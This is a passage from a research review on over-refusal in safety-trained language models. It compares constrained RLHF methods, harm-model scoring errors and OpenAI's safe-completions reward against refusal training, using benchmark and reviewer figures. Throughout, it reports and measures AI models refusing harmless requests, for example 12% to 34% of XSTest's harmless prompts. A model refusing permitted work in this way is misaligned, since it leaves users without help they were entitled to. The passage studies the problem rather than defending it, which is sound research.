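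### Which studies measured over-refusal?

Most of these studies report helpfulness and harm scores, which can hide over-refusal. A model that refuses 5% of harmless requests and answers the rest slightly better may have the same average helpfulness as one that refuses none.

| Method | Do harm scores of +1 and −3 meet a limit of zero? | Main evidence on needless caution |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | XSTest, in a later comparison |
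| RePO | No | Helpfulness scores only |
| High-confidence constraint | Yes, in the final test, given enough prompts | Helpfulness scores only |
| Fixed penalty | Yes, on an unbounded scale | XSTest |
| Primal-dual preference training | Yes | Helpfulness scores only |
| Selection among candidate answers | Yes | Helpfulness scores only |

Pandit and colleagues tested their fixed-penalty model and a Safe RLHF model on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Human reviewers found that the fixed-penalty model correctly answered 225 of the harmless prompts and the Safe RLHF model 221, a difference that could easily be chance. The fixed-penalty model correctly refused 191 of the harmful prompts, compared with 179 for the Safe RLHF model, which is a more convincing improvement.

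The Safe RLHF model failed on about 12% of the harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues' refusal-tuned models refused 21% to 34% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark. This is weak evidence for constraints, since the studies used different starting models and ways of detecting refusals.

The comparison also tested how well the harm models judge answers. When Pandit and colleagues replaced the human reviewers with Safe RLHF's harm model, the Safe RLHF model's count of correct answers to harmless prompts fell from 221 to 18. They attribute the drop to the harm model's sensitivity to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that only explained that a lock can't realistically be picked without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith.

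They also blame the rankings. Five answers to one request give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a harmless answer's score above zero because another answer was more harmless. Their own harm model, which is trained only on labels, gave a count of 225 correct non-refusals for the same Safe RLHF answers, close to the human count.

The fault may be smaller than these figures suggest. Safe RLHF's harm model rated 91% of the Safe RLHF model's answers as safe in Peng and colleagues' tests, but only 9.4% (94 of 1,000) in a separate test by Pandit and colleagues. The two groups used different prompts and may have set the boundary between safe and unsafe differently.

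Even so, a model trained with this kind of harm score answered most harmless prompts. An error that adds the same amount to every answer's score does not change which answer is best at a given λ. It can raise λ by making the model appear to exceed the harm limit. An error directly causes over-refusal only if it raises the scores of useful answers more than those of refusals.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

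Refusal training usually treats a request as either acceptable or not. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how this fails. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. Neither response suits a dual-use request, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

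OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then grades each answer with the rule

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the content policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and a minor or borderline violation is in between. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation.

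The scores below are invented, but they show how the rule would rank answers to a dual-use request.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Guidance with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The safety score is capped at 1, so once an answer complies with the policy, moving it further from harm adds no reward. Each answer's reward depends only on its own scores, so caution on one request cannot offset harm on another. If the request is plainly harmless, a full answer earns close to 1 and a bare refusal earns only 0.1, which gives the model a strong incentive to answer.

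The last row shows that multiplication allows a small violation if it adds enough helpfulness, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy. Only a safety score of s = 0 guarantees a reward of zero. The rule also depends on how the grader scores distance from harm. If the grader mistakenly scored a full answer to a harmless request at 0.4 for safety, a refusal with useful alternatives would earn more.

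OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused requests for instructions for wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. Some of the extra helpfulness may therefore come from the more permissive policy rather than the reward rule.

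### Safe-completions against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. The first was controlled: they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on the same data and with the same amount of safety training, one using refusals and the other using safe-completions. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a newer model trained with safe-completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and collected four answers to each. A language model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, classified each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4, with a bare refusal scoring 1.

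In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on the other two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. The share of safe answers rose without the loss of helpfulness that refusing more dual-use requests would have caused.

The helpfulness scores are weaker evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, they rose only slightly on benign and dual-use prompts but by more than a point on malicious ones. The model should still decline most malicious requests, so that gain probably came mainly from better refusals, with explanations and alternatives, rather than from fewer wrongful refusals. The small gain on benign prompts could reflect fewer refusals or better answers. The averages also exclude unsafe answers, so they don't cover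 the same set of requests for both models.

Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, so their judgement is a useful check on the automatic grader. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which reviewers found that model's answer more helpful than its counterpart's, and the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
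|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Production | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Production | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes were also milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers in the controlled comparison and half as many in the production comparison. One would expect this from a reward that falls with the severity of a violation, because a model that cannot tell exactly where the boundary lies still gets a higher reward by leaving out the most dangerous details.

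On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, but safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3's. The set included harmless prompts that looked risky, to check for over-refusal, but Yuan and colleagues average safety and helpfulness over the whole set and don't report a refusal rate for those prompts.

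Making refusals more helpful does not necessarily make them less frequent. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it answers so that refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives, but it deliberately leaves the boundary between answering and refusing unchanged. A user whose harmless request is wrongly refused therefore gets a more useful refusal but still no direct answer.

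### What refusal rates in deployed systems can show

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5 system card that it used safe-completions in the deployed models, so the comparison with o3 reflects a change that users experienced. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. However, reviewers preferred safe-completions for helpfulness by similar margins in the controlled comparison (23 points) and in production (24 points). This suggests that safety training accounts for much of the production difference, although other changes could have cancelled out.

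A refusal rate measured on a finished product is even harder to trace to an objective, because filters can also block harmless requests. An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Suppose the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and each filter independently blocks 1% of those that reach it. Users then get no answer to about 4% of harmless requests. Halving the model's own refusals would reduce this to about 3%, and so would removing the input filter without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues, for example, roughly matched the refusal rate of their retrained model by adding a probe to the original one.

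The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless prompts that seem harmful and 0.1% of other harmless prompts. If the seemingly harmful prompts make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is 0.3%. If they make up 5%, the same model's rate is 1.1%. A developer with many customers in security or medicine could therefore report a higher rate than a competitor with a more cautious model.

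Running a fixed set of harmless prompts with the filters switched off would remove both effects. To find out what the objective contributes, a developer would also need to compare two models that differ only in their safety training, as in OpenAI's controlled comparison, and report refusals of harmless requests separately from the helpfulness of the answers.
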